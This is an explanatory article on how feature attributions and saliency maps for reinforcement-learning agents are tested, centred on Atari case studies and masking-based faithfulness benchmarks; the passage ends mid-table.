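# Testing feature attributions for agents that act over many steps

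## What does a feature attribution claim about an agent?

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed these scores largely for image classifiers, where they are usually displayed as a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that is brightest where the pixels mattered most. They later applied the technique to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. There they use the maps to explain why a game-playing agent moves left, or what an industrial controller responds to when it starts a compressor. Only an experiment can show whether such a map is correct, and the usual experiment is to hide the bright parts of the input and record what changes. The result is hard to interpret for an agent, because each action changes the situation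 it faces next.

### An agent playing Pong

Many of the examples come from the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis. Two paddles move up and down at the sides of the screen, a ball bounces between them, and a player scores when the other misses. The *state* is everything the game program keeps in memory, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The *observation* is what the agent receives, which here is a grid of pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so designers give the agent either the last few frames together or a network with a memory.

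The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the observation into a probability for each action (up, down, stay). Each run of the agent produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the first serve to the last point. The *return* is the total reward over the trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. Counted from time $t$ it is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

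where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

*State occupancy* is how often each state comes up when a given policy runs, and it depends on the policy as much as on the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with one particular shot that the opponent could not return. Such an agent often reaches the positions that lead up to its shot and rarely reaches many others that the game allows. Its network still outputs action probabilities for those other positions, but Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that these may be arbitrary, even nonsensical.

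### How the maps come about

The method that needs the least computation is to take a gradient, which measures how fast the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a network that computes a value and an advantage. The value $V(s)$ estimates the expected return from the current situation, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ estimates how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average. Their maps show the absolute gradients $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ and, for the best action, $|\nabla_s A(s,a)|$. In the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright on the score and along the road towards the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map stayed mostly dark until a car was immediately ahead. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes,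 and Greydanus and colleagues object that following it tends to move the image away from realistic frames.

Their own method removes information by blurring. For a pixel at position $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, it makes a blurred copy of the frame, $B_t$, and blends that copy into the original around the pixel, which gives the altered frame

$$I'_t = M_{ij}\odot B_t + (1-M_{ij})\odot I_t.$$

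The mask $M_{ij}$ is a soft-edged round spot, strongest at $(i,j)$ and fading to nothing further out, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the ball is at that place, it turns into a smudge and its position becomes uncertain. The network then runs twice, once on the original frames $I_{1:t}$ and once on $I'_{1:t}$, where the last frame alone carries the blur. The score is half the squared distance between the two outputs:

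$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, one raw number per action, which the network's last step converts into probabilities. Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring one spot changes them to 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The score for that spot is ½ × (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives the map. A second map uses the value estimate instead of the logits.

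The formula limits what a bright or dark spot can mean. The score is unsigned, and it measures change in the logits rather than in the agent's actions. If a blur raised every logit by the same amount, the score would be positive but every action probability would stay the same. The blur also changes only the newest frame. In Pong, with the ball approaching, Greydanus and colleagues found that the map was bright on the agent's paddle and dark nearly everywhere else, including on the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable course and needed little from each new frame. But their network had a memory, as they acknowledge, and earlier frames showing the ball had already fed into it. An agent that depended heavily on the ball but had fixed its path several frames earlier could produce the same dark patch.

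Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored whole objects, because people find pixel maps hard to read. Their system locates objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them. It then paints one object over in the background colour, which gives an altered frame $s_o$, and computes

$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a).$$

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. An object's score $w$ is positive if removing the object lowers this estimate, in which case the object counts as "good". The score is negative if removal raises the estimate, as one would expect for a dangerous ghost in Ms. Pac-Man.

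### Faithful or merely plausible

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an attribution matches what the agent depends on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the attribution looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that explanations can help people perform better without being faithful. In their example, a text model's explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

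Some of the early evidence for agent maps came from testing what people make of them. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether a set of object maps belonged to a clip of play they had just watched. The answers were right 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two agents playing the video game Breakout. One agent had trained on frames with "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's next move, and the other on frames with random hint pixels. From video alone, 35.5% of the students picked the second agent as the more robust, and 58.1% did with saliency maps.

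The hint pixels are better evidence. The experimenters planted them for the agent to rely on, and in all three games they tried, the maps clearly separated the agents with useful hints from those without. But they inferred the reliance from the design of the training rather than measuring it separately, and in some frames the map was also bright on the ball.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, gives a stricter definition, under which a faithful map marks every image region that substantially influences the output and no other region. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the verdicts can vary. Applying the definition to an agent first requires deciding what counts as "the output",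 which is difficult.

### Action, return or estimate

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things that an attribution may explain. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs that each show the direction and distance to its destination.

- *Behaviour* is the action the agent takes in a given situation. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the direction on the sign explains the turn.
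- *Outcome* is what follows from the agent's actions, usually the return it obtains. The route to the left is equally long, so that same sign makes no difference to the distance the car travels.
- *Prediction* is an estimate of the outcome, most often the agent's own estimate of its return. The distance on the sign plays no part in the car's steering, yet it improves an estimate of how far the car still has to go.

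(Usage varies. Rachum and colleagues reserve "behavior" for a pattern of actions that recurs over many episodes.)

By this division, a blur map over logits concerns behaviour, and any map over the value estimate concerns prediction. Object saliency is easier to misread, because the agent uses the same action values both to estimate its return and to choose its move. Suppose the Ms. Pac-Man network values going right at 10 and going left at 8, and covering a ghost raises both values by 3. The ghost gets a score of −3 because it lowers the predicted return, but the agent goes right either way, so at this moment the ghost doesn't affect its behaviour. None of the three kinds of map measures an outcome, because the agent never plays on with the altered input.

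### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar states

An agent's action affects what it observes next, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next picture it receives. If someone covers a dog's ears and the label changes from "dog" to "seal", the next picture is still the same. In a game, state $s_t$ produces observation $o_t$, the policy turns $o_t$ into action $a_t$, and $a_t$ helps determine the next state $s_{t+1}$, which produces $o_{t+1}$. If someone covers the ball in one frame of Pong, the paddle may go down instead of up, and the next frame will then show the paddle in a different place even though nothing in that frame is covered. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which tests saliency maps of Atari agents, starts from this contrast between a single mapping from image to label and a series of actions whose effects interact over long periods.

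Hiding a feature can therefore take an agent *off-distribution* in two ways. Off-distribution means unlike what the agent encountered in training or encounters in normal operation.

One example of an *off-distribution input* is a Pong frame with a smudge where the ball should be. The game's state is ordinary and the ball is still there in the simulator, but the picture is wrong. Atrey and colleagues explain that a game draws its pixels from its state by a fixed procedure. Masking produces pictures inconsistent with that procedure, and the network's function "may not be well-defined" for them.

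In an *off-distribution state*, the game draws the screen correctly, but the agent rarely encounters that situation. For example, a winning agent almost never leaves the paddle at the bottom of the screen while the ball flies towards the top corner.

Masking a saved frame and recording the new output creates at most the first problem. Letting the agent act on masked frames can create both. The second tends to grow, because a poor move leads to an unfamiliar position, where the next move is likely to be poor too. If $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_m$ is the same network with a mask over its input, then frames saved from normal play follow the state occupancy of $\pi$, whereas the return from a masked run depends on the state occupancy of $\pi_m$.

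Suppose the Pong agent plays a whole match with the ball masked and loses. It may have lost because it needed to know where the ball was. Or the mask, as a strange pattern of pixels, may have pushed the paddle off course, and the agent then spent the rest of the match in positions it had never learned to handle. The final score could be the same in either case. Masking the score display could also make the agent lose points in the second way, even though no player needs the display to return the ball.

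### From single states to whole policies

Attributions computed one state at a time are still commonly used to explain entire control policies. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. They averaged the absolute gradient of the action with respect to each input over 800 randomly generated input states. For another 120 sampled states, they computed SHAP values, which use Shapley values, a rule from game theory, to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Air pressure ranked first by both methods, usually followed by the demand forecast. They conclude that these two inputs dominate the policy's decisions, and they count the finding in favour of using the controller in a real plant.

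This is a reasonable account of behaviour on those inputs. But sampling states at random ignores how often the running controller visits them, so a combination of pressure and demand that it never reaches counts as much as one it holds all day. The paper also reports SHAP values over time, along sequences where the pressure either stayed constant or followed a preset wave. In a real tank the pressure depends on what the compressors have just done, so these sequences leave out the effect of each action on the next input. The energy saving was about 4% over the installed controller on a representative day, but the attributions don't show which input produced it.

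They also rely on plausibility to interpret the results. After only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor first, which they describe as an incorrect identification. The ranking may have been correct, because a barely trained network can depend on an input that no engineer would choose, and a faithful attribution would have to reflect that dependence.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) address the sampling problem in *ReShap*. They recorded 1,000 episodes in each of two Atari games and one physics simulation, compressed each observation into 16 features, and computed SHAP values in states the agents had visited. They warn that naive masking may produce off-distribution cases, so they fill in hidden features from states the policy normally meets. Each score still concerns the choice of action in one state. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, and its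 attributions were negligible. This is correct as a description of its behaviour, since a constant action depends on no input, but it doesn't show how well the agent scored in the game.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) profile agents for Pong and other games by averaging saliency over 50 fixed inputs. They state that these profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features in question. They test this in separate experiments where the agents act, sometimes in altered versions of the game.

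## What happened when saliency maps of Atari agents were tested?

For several years, papers had paired saliency maps of game-playing agents with brief claims about what the agent was doing. In a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Atrey and colleagues examined how well supported those claims were. They surveyed the published claims, developed a way to test such claims, and tried it on three hypotheses of their own.

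### Forty-six claims and three experiments

The survey covered 90 papers that cited the first descriptions of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps (Wang et al.), blur maps (Greydanus et al.), object maps (Iyer et al.) and attention maps. Attention maps show the weights that a network's attention layer computes over regions of the image as it chooses an action. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 such claims.

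All 46 claims treat a bright region as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. One claim, about the racing game Enduro, is that the agent "celebrates in advance", because the bright region moves from the cars to the mileage counter shortly before the agent reaches its target.

Only three claims, or 7%, came with a further experiment. Annasamy and Sycara tested two of them. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. For the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected from their images of the submarine game Seaquest that an agent had not learned to surface when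 its oxygen ran low. They let it play and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

The 7% is a share of 46 claims, most of which come from a few papers. Yang and colleagues made 17 of them and Greydanus and colleagues made 8. The list omits the hint-pixel experiment, in which Greydanus and colleagues ran a controlled test of their maps. The survey shows that researchers rarely tested their claims, but it doesn't measure how often the claims were wrong.

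Some claims could not be tested as worded. One paper on Seaquest reported that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would count against this. They also suspected that observers were biased. People understand a video game as a set of objects that cause things to happen, so they expect a bright patch to represent the network's concept of a ball or a paddle, and a row of bright patches to represent a plan.

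### A claim that an experiment can contradict

Their remedy was a template for stating what a map is supposed to show:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

A representation here is something the network computes from the pixels, such as an internal signal that an object is present. The standard example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Once a column of bricks is gone, the ball can fly through the gap and bounce along the top, clearing many bricks quickly. Researchers have often said that agents learn to dig such tunnels. In the template's form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

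The template leads to the prediction that, if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency on a tunnel should look much the same wherever the tunnel is. The reason given is that the network's weights no longer change after training. This does not fully support the prediction, because fixed weights guarantee only that the same picture produces the same map. An agent could recognise every tunnel and still depend more on one that the ball is about to reach.

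Testing the prediction also requires moving the tunnel while keeping it a tunnel. The study sorts changes to a game image into three classes.

| Class of intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | reflecting the board across a line of symmetry |
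| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player to a new position |

In research on causal models, a "fat-hand" manipulation is aimed at one thing but unintentionally alters others. Whether a change is fat-hand or semantics-preserving depends on the concept in question. For example, shifting a tunnel sideways preserves "there is a tunnel here" but changes "the tunnel is on the left". Blur maps rely on distorting the image. Semantics-preserving changes are better for testing hypotheses because the game renders the new image and the concept stays intact.

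Making such changes requires access to the game's state, and the usual Atari emulator offers very little. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that their research group had first described in *ToyBox* (2018). *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes it more fully. The suite contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. An experimenter can pause a game at any point, export and edit its state, and resume play. The copies are not exact because the original source code is unavailable. To compare them with the originals, the developers trained ten agents with each of three algorithms. They found broadly similar performance on both versions, except in Space Invaders, where the copy has only one level and scores are not comparable.

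### The tunnel in Breakout

For the case studies, the experimenters trained agents for 40 million steps with A2C, an algorithm whose network has one output for choosing actions and another for estimating value. They formed hypotheses by watching episodes with the maps overlaid and picking out behaviour that seemed atypical, interesting or popular. They computed gradient, blur and object maps for each altered state.

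The first hypothesis concerned tunnels. In the original frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. It dimmed when the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left and brightened when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so its nearness might have explained the difference, but when they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, the brightness still did not follow the tunnel. Reflecting the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together, did not preserve the pattern either. The experimenters concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, and that a region lighting up just after a tunnel appears doesn't show that the tunnel caused it.

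They reported this result with altered frames rather than statistics, and did not record where the agent then sent the ball. The agent may also never have reached the reflected board in training, even though the game draws it correctly.

Tosch and colleagues had tested the behaviour directly, on an agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO. For each brick in turn, they removed every other brick in its column, so that a single brick blocked a finished tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. They expected some symmetry in these times across the board if the agent could build tunnels. Instead, the agent hit bricks in one central column very quickly. It was slower to hit those in the column to its left and some at the upper left, and the rest all took about equally long. In play, it hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the bricks. These results are better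 evidence against deliberate tunnelling than the saliency maps because they measure the agent's behaviour.

### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. On the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, even though players don't need the score to decide which way to turn. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same situation. An agent that repeated a route would therefore have the same score at the same place each time, and could use the score to work out where it was. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to do this and so followed similar paths from game to game.

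The experimenters altered the score in four ways:

- *Intermittent reset* set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- *Random varying* replaced it every 5 to 20 steps with a random number from 1 to 200.
- *Fixed* held it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- *Decremented* started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They tracked the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a box around the score over the first 1,000 steps, averaging the results over 50 samples. All four alterations changed the reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its values in the unaltered game.

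For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the intermittent reset. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. According to the main text, all but one of the correlations are statistically insignificant, but in the appendix only the one for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20), and the other three have p-values below 0.001.

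Those p-values deserve little trust, whether high or low, because they treat 1,000 successive steps as independent observations. The experimenters also set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value after an early death, so from then on both differed from the normal game simply because the agent was dead. The finding that the relation is weak is more reliable. Atrey and colleagues conclude from it that saliency underdetermines behaviour, since nearly the same map can accompany quite different play.

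Changing the score changed how the agent played, so the saliency maps correctly highlighted pixels that mattered. They did not show how the agent used the score or how badly a given change to it would hurt the agent's play.

The drop in reward is as ambiguous as one caused by masking. In normal play, the score always matches how much of the maze the player has covered. The agent had never encountered a random score beside a half-finished maze, or a score of 3,000 at the start, so these combinations might have disrupted it even if it did not use the score to track its progress through the maze.

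### The distance to enemies

In the saliency maps for Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter to the experimenters than distant ones. Their third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided running into them.

The researchers first checked this hypothesis without changing the game. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, they recorded how salient each of the five enemies was and how far it was from the player, adding the horizontal and vertical gaps to get the distance. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther at each step and measured the saliency again. In the following table, a negative correlation means that nearer enemies were more salient.

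| Map | Correlation by observation (five enemies) | Correlation by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five |

Atrey and colleagues concluded from these numbers that there was no correlation and no causal dependence. That fits the object maps fairly well, since their correlations have mixed signs. (The −0.298 is probably a misprint, because its p-value of 0.35 would correspond to about −0.03 over 1,000 frames.) Their conclusion does not fit the blur maps, where the correlation was negative for all five enemies, with very small p-values, so the experimenters' impression had some basis.

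Most of that relation disappeared under intervention. It remained detectable for one enemy, at −0.126, though the other four were salient less often and so had smaller samples. A plausible explanation is that an enemy's distance and its saliency both vary with the stage of the episode and where the player is in the maze. The zeros for gradient maps are harder to interpret because the p-values are also printed as zero, which suggests the measured saliency did not vary.

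The maps may also have been correct about this agent. In the standard game, enemies move in fixed loops, which Toybox reproduces with a stored list of positions called a lookup table. Tosch and colleagues took an agent trained with A2C against such enemies and changed the movement rule so that the enemies wandered at random or chased the player. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well by jumping, which lets the player bypass enemies. With jumping disabled, it died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. The researchers inferred that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid them. Such an agent has little use for the distance to enemies, so a faithful map of it would not track that distance either.

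### What "exploratory" permits

Atrey and colleagues conclude in their study's title that saliency maps are exploratory tools, not explanatory ones. A map can help a researcher decide what to investigate, but it is not enough on its own to show that the agent recognises tunnels, fears ghosts or plans a shot. Atrey and colleagues require such a claim to be stated in advance and supported by another source, preferably an experiment on the game's state.

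Debugging is a good example of the permitted use. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) describe an agent that scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network, although its program contained mistakes. Gradient maps looked orderly for the network's advantage branch but strong and chaotic for its value branch. This difference led them to two errors, which they confirmed in the code: a wrongly connected layer and a fault where the branches merged.

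In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adopt the distinction explicitly. They compare agents' blur maps with a model of where expert human players look, and recommend studying the frames where the two differ because those are more likely to yield useful hypotheses. In one Breakout frame just before a lost life, the agent's map did not mark the ball, which suggested that the agent had failed to perceive it. In another, the map marked the ball but the agent still missed, which suggested that it had chosen a poor action. Both explanations remain hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the ball and observing how the paddle responds.

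In their data, maps from agents trained with five different random seeds correlated at 0.924 on average. This agreement shows that a map isn't an accident of one training run, but it doesn't prove that the map is accurate, because all five agents could share a map that misdescribes them.

The three case studies are counterexamples, which are enough to refute the assumption that a plausible reading of a saliency map is reliable. They can't supply a failure rate, because the experimenters chose the hypotheses themselves instead of sampling from the 46 published claims, and they used only two games and one training algorithm. They call their choice of model arbitrary and emphasize the method. They also describe both games as deterministic, although Tosch and colleagues report nondeterministic elements in Toybox's Breakout. Determinism matters most for the score in Amidar, which can identify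 a point in the game only if the game repeats exactly. According to the study, repeated interventions would also not work well on agents with memory.

The tests check whether saliency changes as a human hypothesis predicts. A test of faithfulness would instead check whether the highlighted pixels drive the agent's actions, and a map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. The template ends in a behaviour, but only the study of the score measured how well the agent performed, while the other two recorded only saliency.

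### Faulty map or faulty reading

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) object that the method depends on people inspecting maps by hand, both to form a hypothesis and to verify it. If the hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or the observer may have misread an accurate map.

This objection does not change the practical warning, because anyone who explains an agent from a saliency map depends on both the map and their own reading of it, and a fault in either spoils the explanation. The objection does matter for choosing a remedy, since a faulty map calls for a better method and a faulty reading calls for more careful claims. It also applies more to the tunnel study, which relied heavily on manual inspection, than to the two Amidar studies, which used numerical measurements to test the hypotheses.

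Saliency maps can mislead because the maps are flawed or because readers misinterpret them, and there is some evidence for both. In their benchmark, Huber and colleagues found that blur maps barely changed when the parameters of the network's output layer were randomised, even though that layer affects the choice of action most directly. They also note that a game's score indicates how well the game is going, and that most methods highlighted it in Pac-Man. A method designed to isolate the chosen action did not highlight the score in any of the maps they looked at. A reader who assumes that the agent uses a highlighted score to choose its moves may therefore be mistaken, because the score may matter only to the agent's estimate of how well it is doing. This explanation is incomplete for Amidar, however, where altering the score changed how the agent played.

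Recording the agent's action probabilities along with the saliency in each altered state can show whether the hypothesis or the map is wrong. Suppose an enemy moves next to the player. If neither the probabilities nor the saliency changes, the map is consistent with the agent's behavior and the hypothesis was wrong. If the probabilities change sharply but the saliency doesn't, the map fails to reflect something that affects the agent's choice.

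### Later readings and a related test

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) concludes from the result that saliency maps alone should not be used to explain behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) makes the weaker claim that saliency is helpful but insufficient on its own. It also says the study showed that saliency need not correspond to an agent's underlying representation. This goes slightly beyond the experiments, which measured saliency and reward but did not examine the representation directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the study's categories of saliency map.

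Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or refutation of the three case studies. The closest later test is by Beylier and colleagues, who cite the 7% figure as a reason to combine maps with experiments. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and measured how much of the saliency fell on the bricks. The share was about 60% for DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, and for its variant QR-DQN. It was about 20% for A2C and PPO.

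They then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which drew little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. Here the maps matched a difference in behaviour that had not shown up in the ordinary game scores. But the failures are ambiguous, because the agents had never seen bricks of the new colour.

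Given this result, Atrey and colleagues' finding about tunnels may not hold for agents that depend more heavily on the bricks. They tested an agent trained with A2C, one of the two algorithms with little saliency on the bricks, whereas tunnelling first became famous in DQN agents.

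## Can an attribution be checked on single frames?

Saliency maps are easiest to check on saved frames. An experimenter records frames from the agent's normal play, masks parts of each frame in the order given by the map, and measures how the network's output changes. This *recorded-state test* never lets the agent act on a masked frame, so masking cannot lead the agent into unfamiliar states. But the masked frames are still unfamiliar inputs, and a map can pass or fail because of how the network happens to react to them.

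### Inserting and deleting pixels

Most recorded-state tests follow one of two procedures from image classification. The *insertion test* starts from a fully masked picture and restores the pixels in order of importance, beginning with the brightest on the map. After each step, the experimenter runs the network on the partly restored picture and records its output for the class or action in question. The *deletion test* starts from the real picture and masks the most important pixels first. If the map is good, the output should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

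The score is the area under the curve that plots this output against the share of pixels restored or removed. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion score as an average over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta(x,x_{T_i})$$

$d$ is the number of pixels, $T_i$ is the set of the $i$ most important pixels, and $x_{T_i}$ is the picture with only those pixels visible. The function $\delta$ measures how strongly the network's output still favors the original answer, for example by the probability of the original class.

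Suppose a Pong frame has four parts, and the network's support for "up" is 1.0 on the full frame. One map ranks the ball first, then the paddle, the score and the background. Restoring the parts in that order gives support of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so the map scores the average, 0.875. A map with the reverse order might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, for an average of 0.375.

Insertion tests whether the marked pixels are enough to support the output, and deletion tests whether the output depends on them. An agent might go up if it sees either the ball in a certain place or a hint pixel. A map that marks only the hint does very well on insertion, because the hint alone restores the output, but badly on deletion, because the ball is still visible after the hint is removed. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove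 that one-step versions of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that such disagreements often come from different claims about the model, not from measurement errors.

### Lost information and strange pictures

A masked pixel still has to contain something. Experimenters commonly use black for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion, and some use random noise. Whatever they choose, the network's output can change for two reasons, which a little algebra separates. Let $q(I)$ be the output on the real frame $I$ and $q(I_m)$ the output on its masked copy. Let $\bar q$ be the average output over all the ordinary frames that match $I$ wherever it is still visible. Then

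$$q(I)-q(I_m)=\underbrace{[\,q(I)-\bar q\,]}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{[\,\bar q-q(I_m)\,]}_{\text{reaction to a strange picture}}$$

The test measures only the sum of the two terms. If a black square over the ball lowers the output from 2.0 to 0.5 and $\bar q$ is 1.8, the missing ball accounts for 0.2 of the drop and the square itself for 1.3. They can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a small change in the output doesn't prove that the hidden pixels were unimportant.

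*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Under "agreement", the attribution must predict the effects of a specified set of interventions. Under "validity", the model must be able to handle the altered inputs, which for masking means that it was trained on masked inputs. Ordinary masking tests fail the second condition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more broadly that every attribution method assumes something about what an absent feature means.

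*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast scans, shows how much unnatural images can affect a test's results. In its deletion test, where lower scores are better, the experimenters first filled the hidden patches with a black far outside the normal range of brightness. The real saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random map scored 0.355, so the methods looked no better than random.

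They then removed the patches inside the network instead of blacking them out. Their classifier was a transformer, which combines information from an image's patches through attention, and they left the hidden patches out of the attention calculation. The random map now scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The black patches had probably disturbed the network so badly that their position hardly mattered. However, a test that separates good scores from bad ones more clearly may still rank the methods incorrectly. The fix also needs a transformer, and most of the Atari agents in this literature use convolutional networks, which have no equivalent step.

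### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André ran the most thorough test of this kind on game-playing agents, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five methods that all hide parts of the frame and measure the effect, but in different ways:

- *Occlusion Sensitivity* moves a square of a single colour across the frame and records how far the value of the chosen action falls.
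- *Noise Sensitivity* is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions.
- *RISE* multiplies the frame by many random masks. A pixel scores highly if the network's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- *LIME* divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches remain. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the frame.
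- *SARFA*, which Puri and colleagues designed for agents, looks for effects specific to the chosen action. It combines the fall in that action's probability, $\Delta p$, with a number $K$ that is close to 1 if the relative preferences among the other actions stay the same. The score is $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, which is high only if both numbers are high.

Huber and colleagues studied DQN agents trained on four games. They chose two that this algorithm plays well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite). They took 1,000 states from each game and ran an insertion test that restored 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions at a time. They left out the deletion test because it resembles the way these attribution maps are made.

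They scored each map on two outputs. For the *state value*, they used the network's value for the chosen action, divided by its value on the real frame. For the *advantage*, they subtracted the average over all actions:

$$A(I,a)=q(I,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A}q(I,a')$$

An object that raises the value of every action by the same amount affects the first measure but not the second. The researchers ran both measures twice, masking with black and then with random pixel values, and included random maps for comparison.

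The insertion test favored the methods because the researchers used it to choose each method's settings. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied states and, for each method, kept the combination that did best on the test among those that took at most three seconds per map.

No method did well on every measure. With black masking, Occlusion Sensitivity had the highest state-value scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA had the highest advantage scores in every game but Breakout. Both did poorly when the test used random pixels instead. SARFA's advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 1.70 to −0.74, below the −0.22 of a random map. RISE came closest to working throughout, but it scored far below Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA on the measures where they did best.

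Huber and colleagues suspected that the colour used to build the map was responsible, so they repeated the test with grey squares for Occlusion Sensitivity, without changing its other settings. The table gives the average state-value scores.

| Game | Map | Test with black | Test with random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
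| Ms. Pac-Man | Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 |
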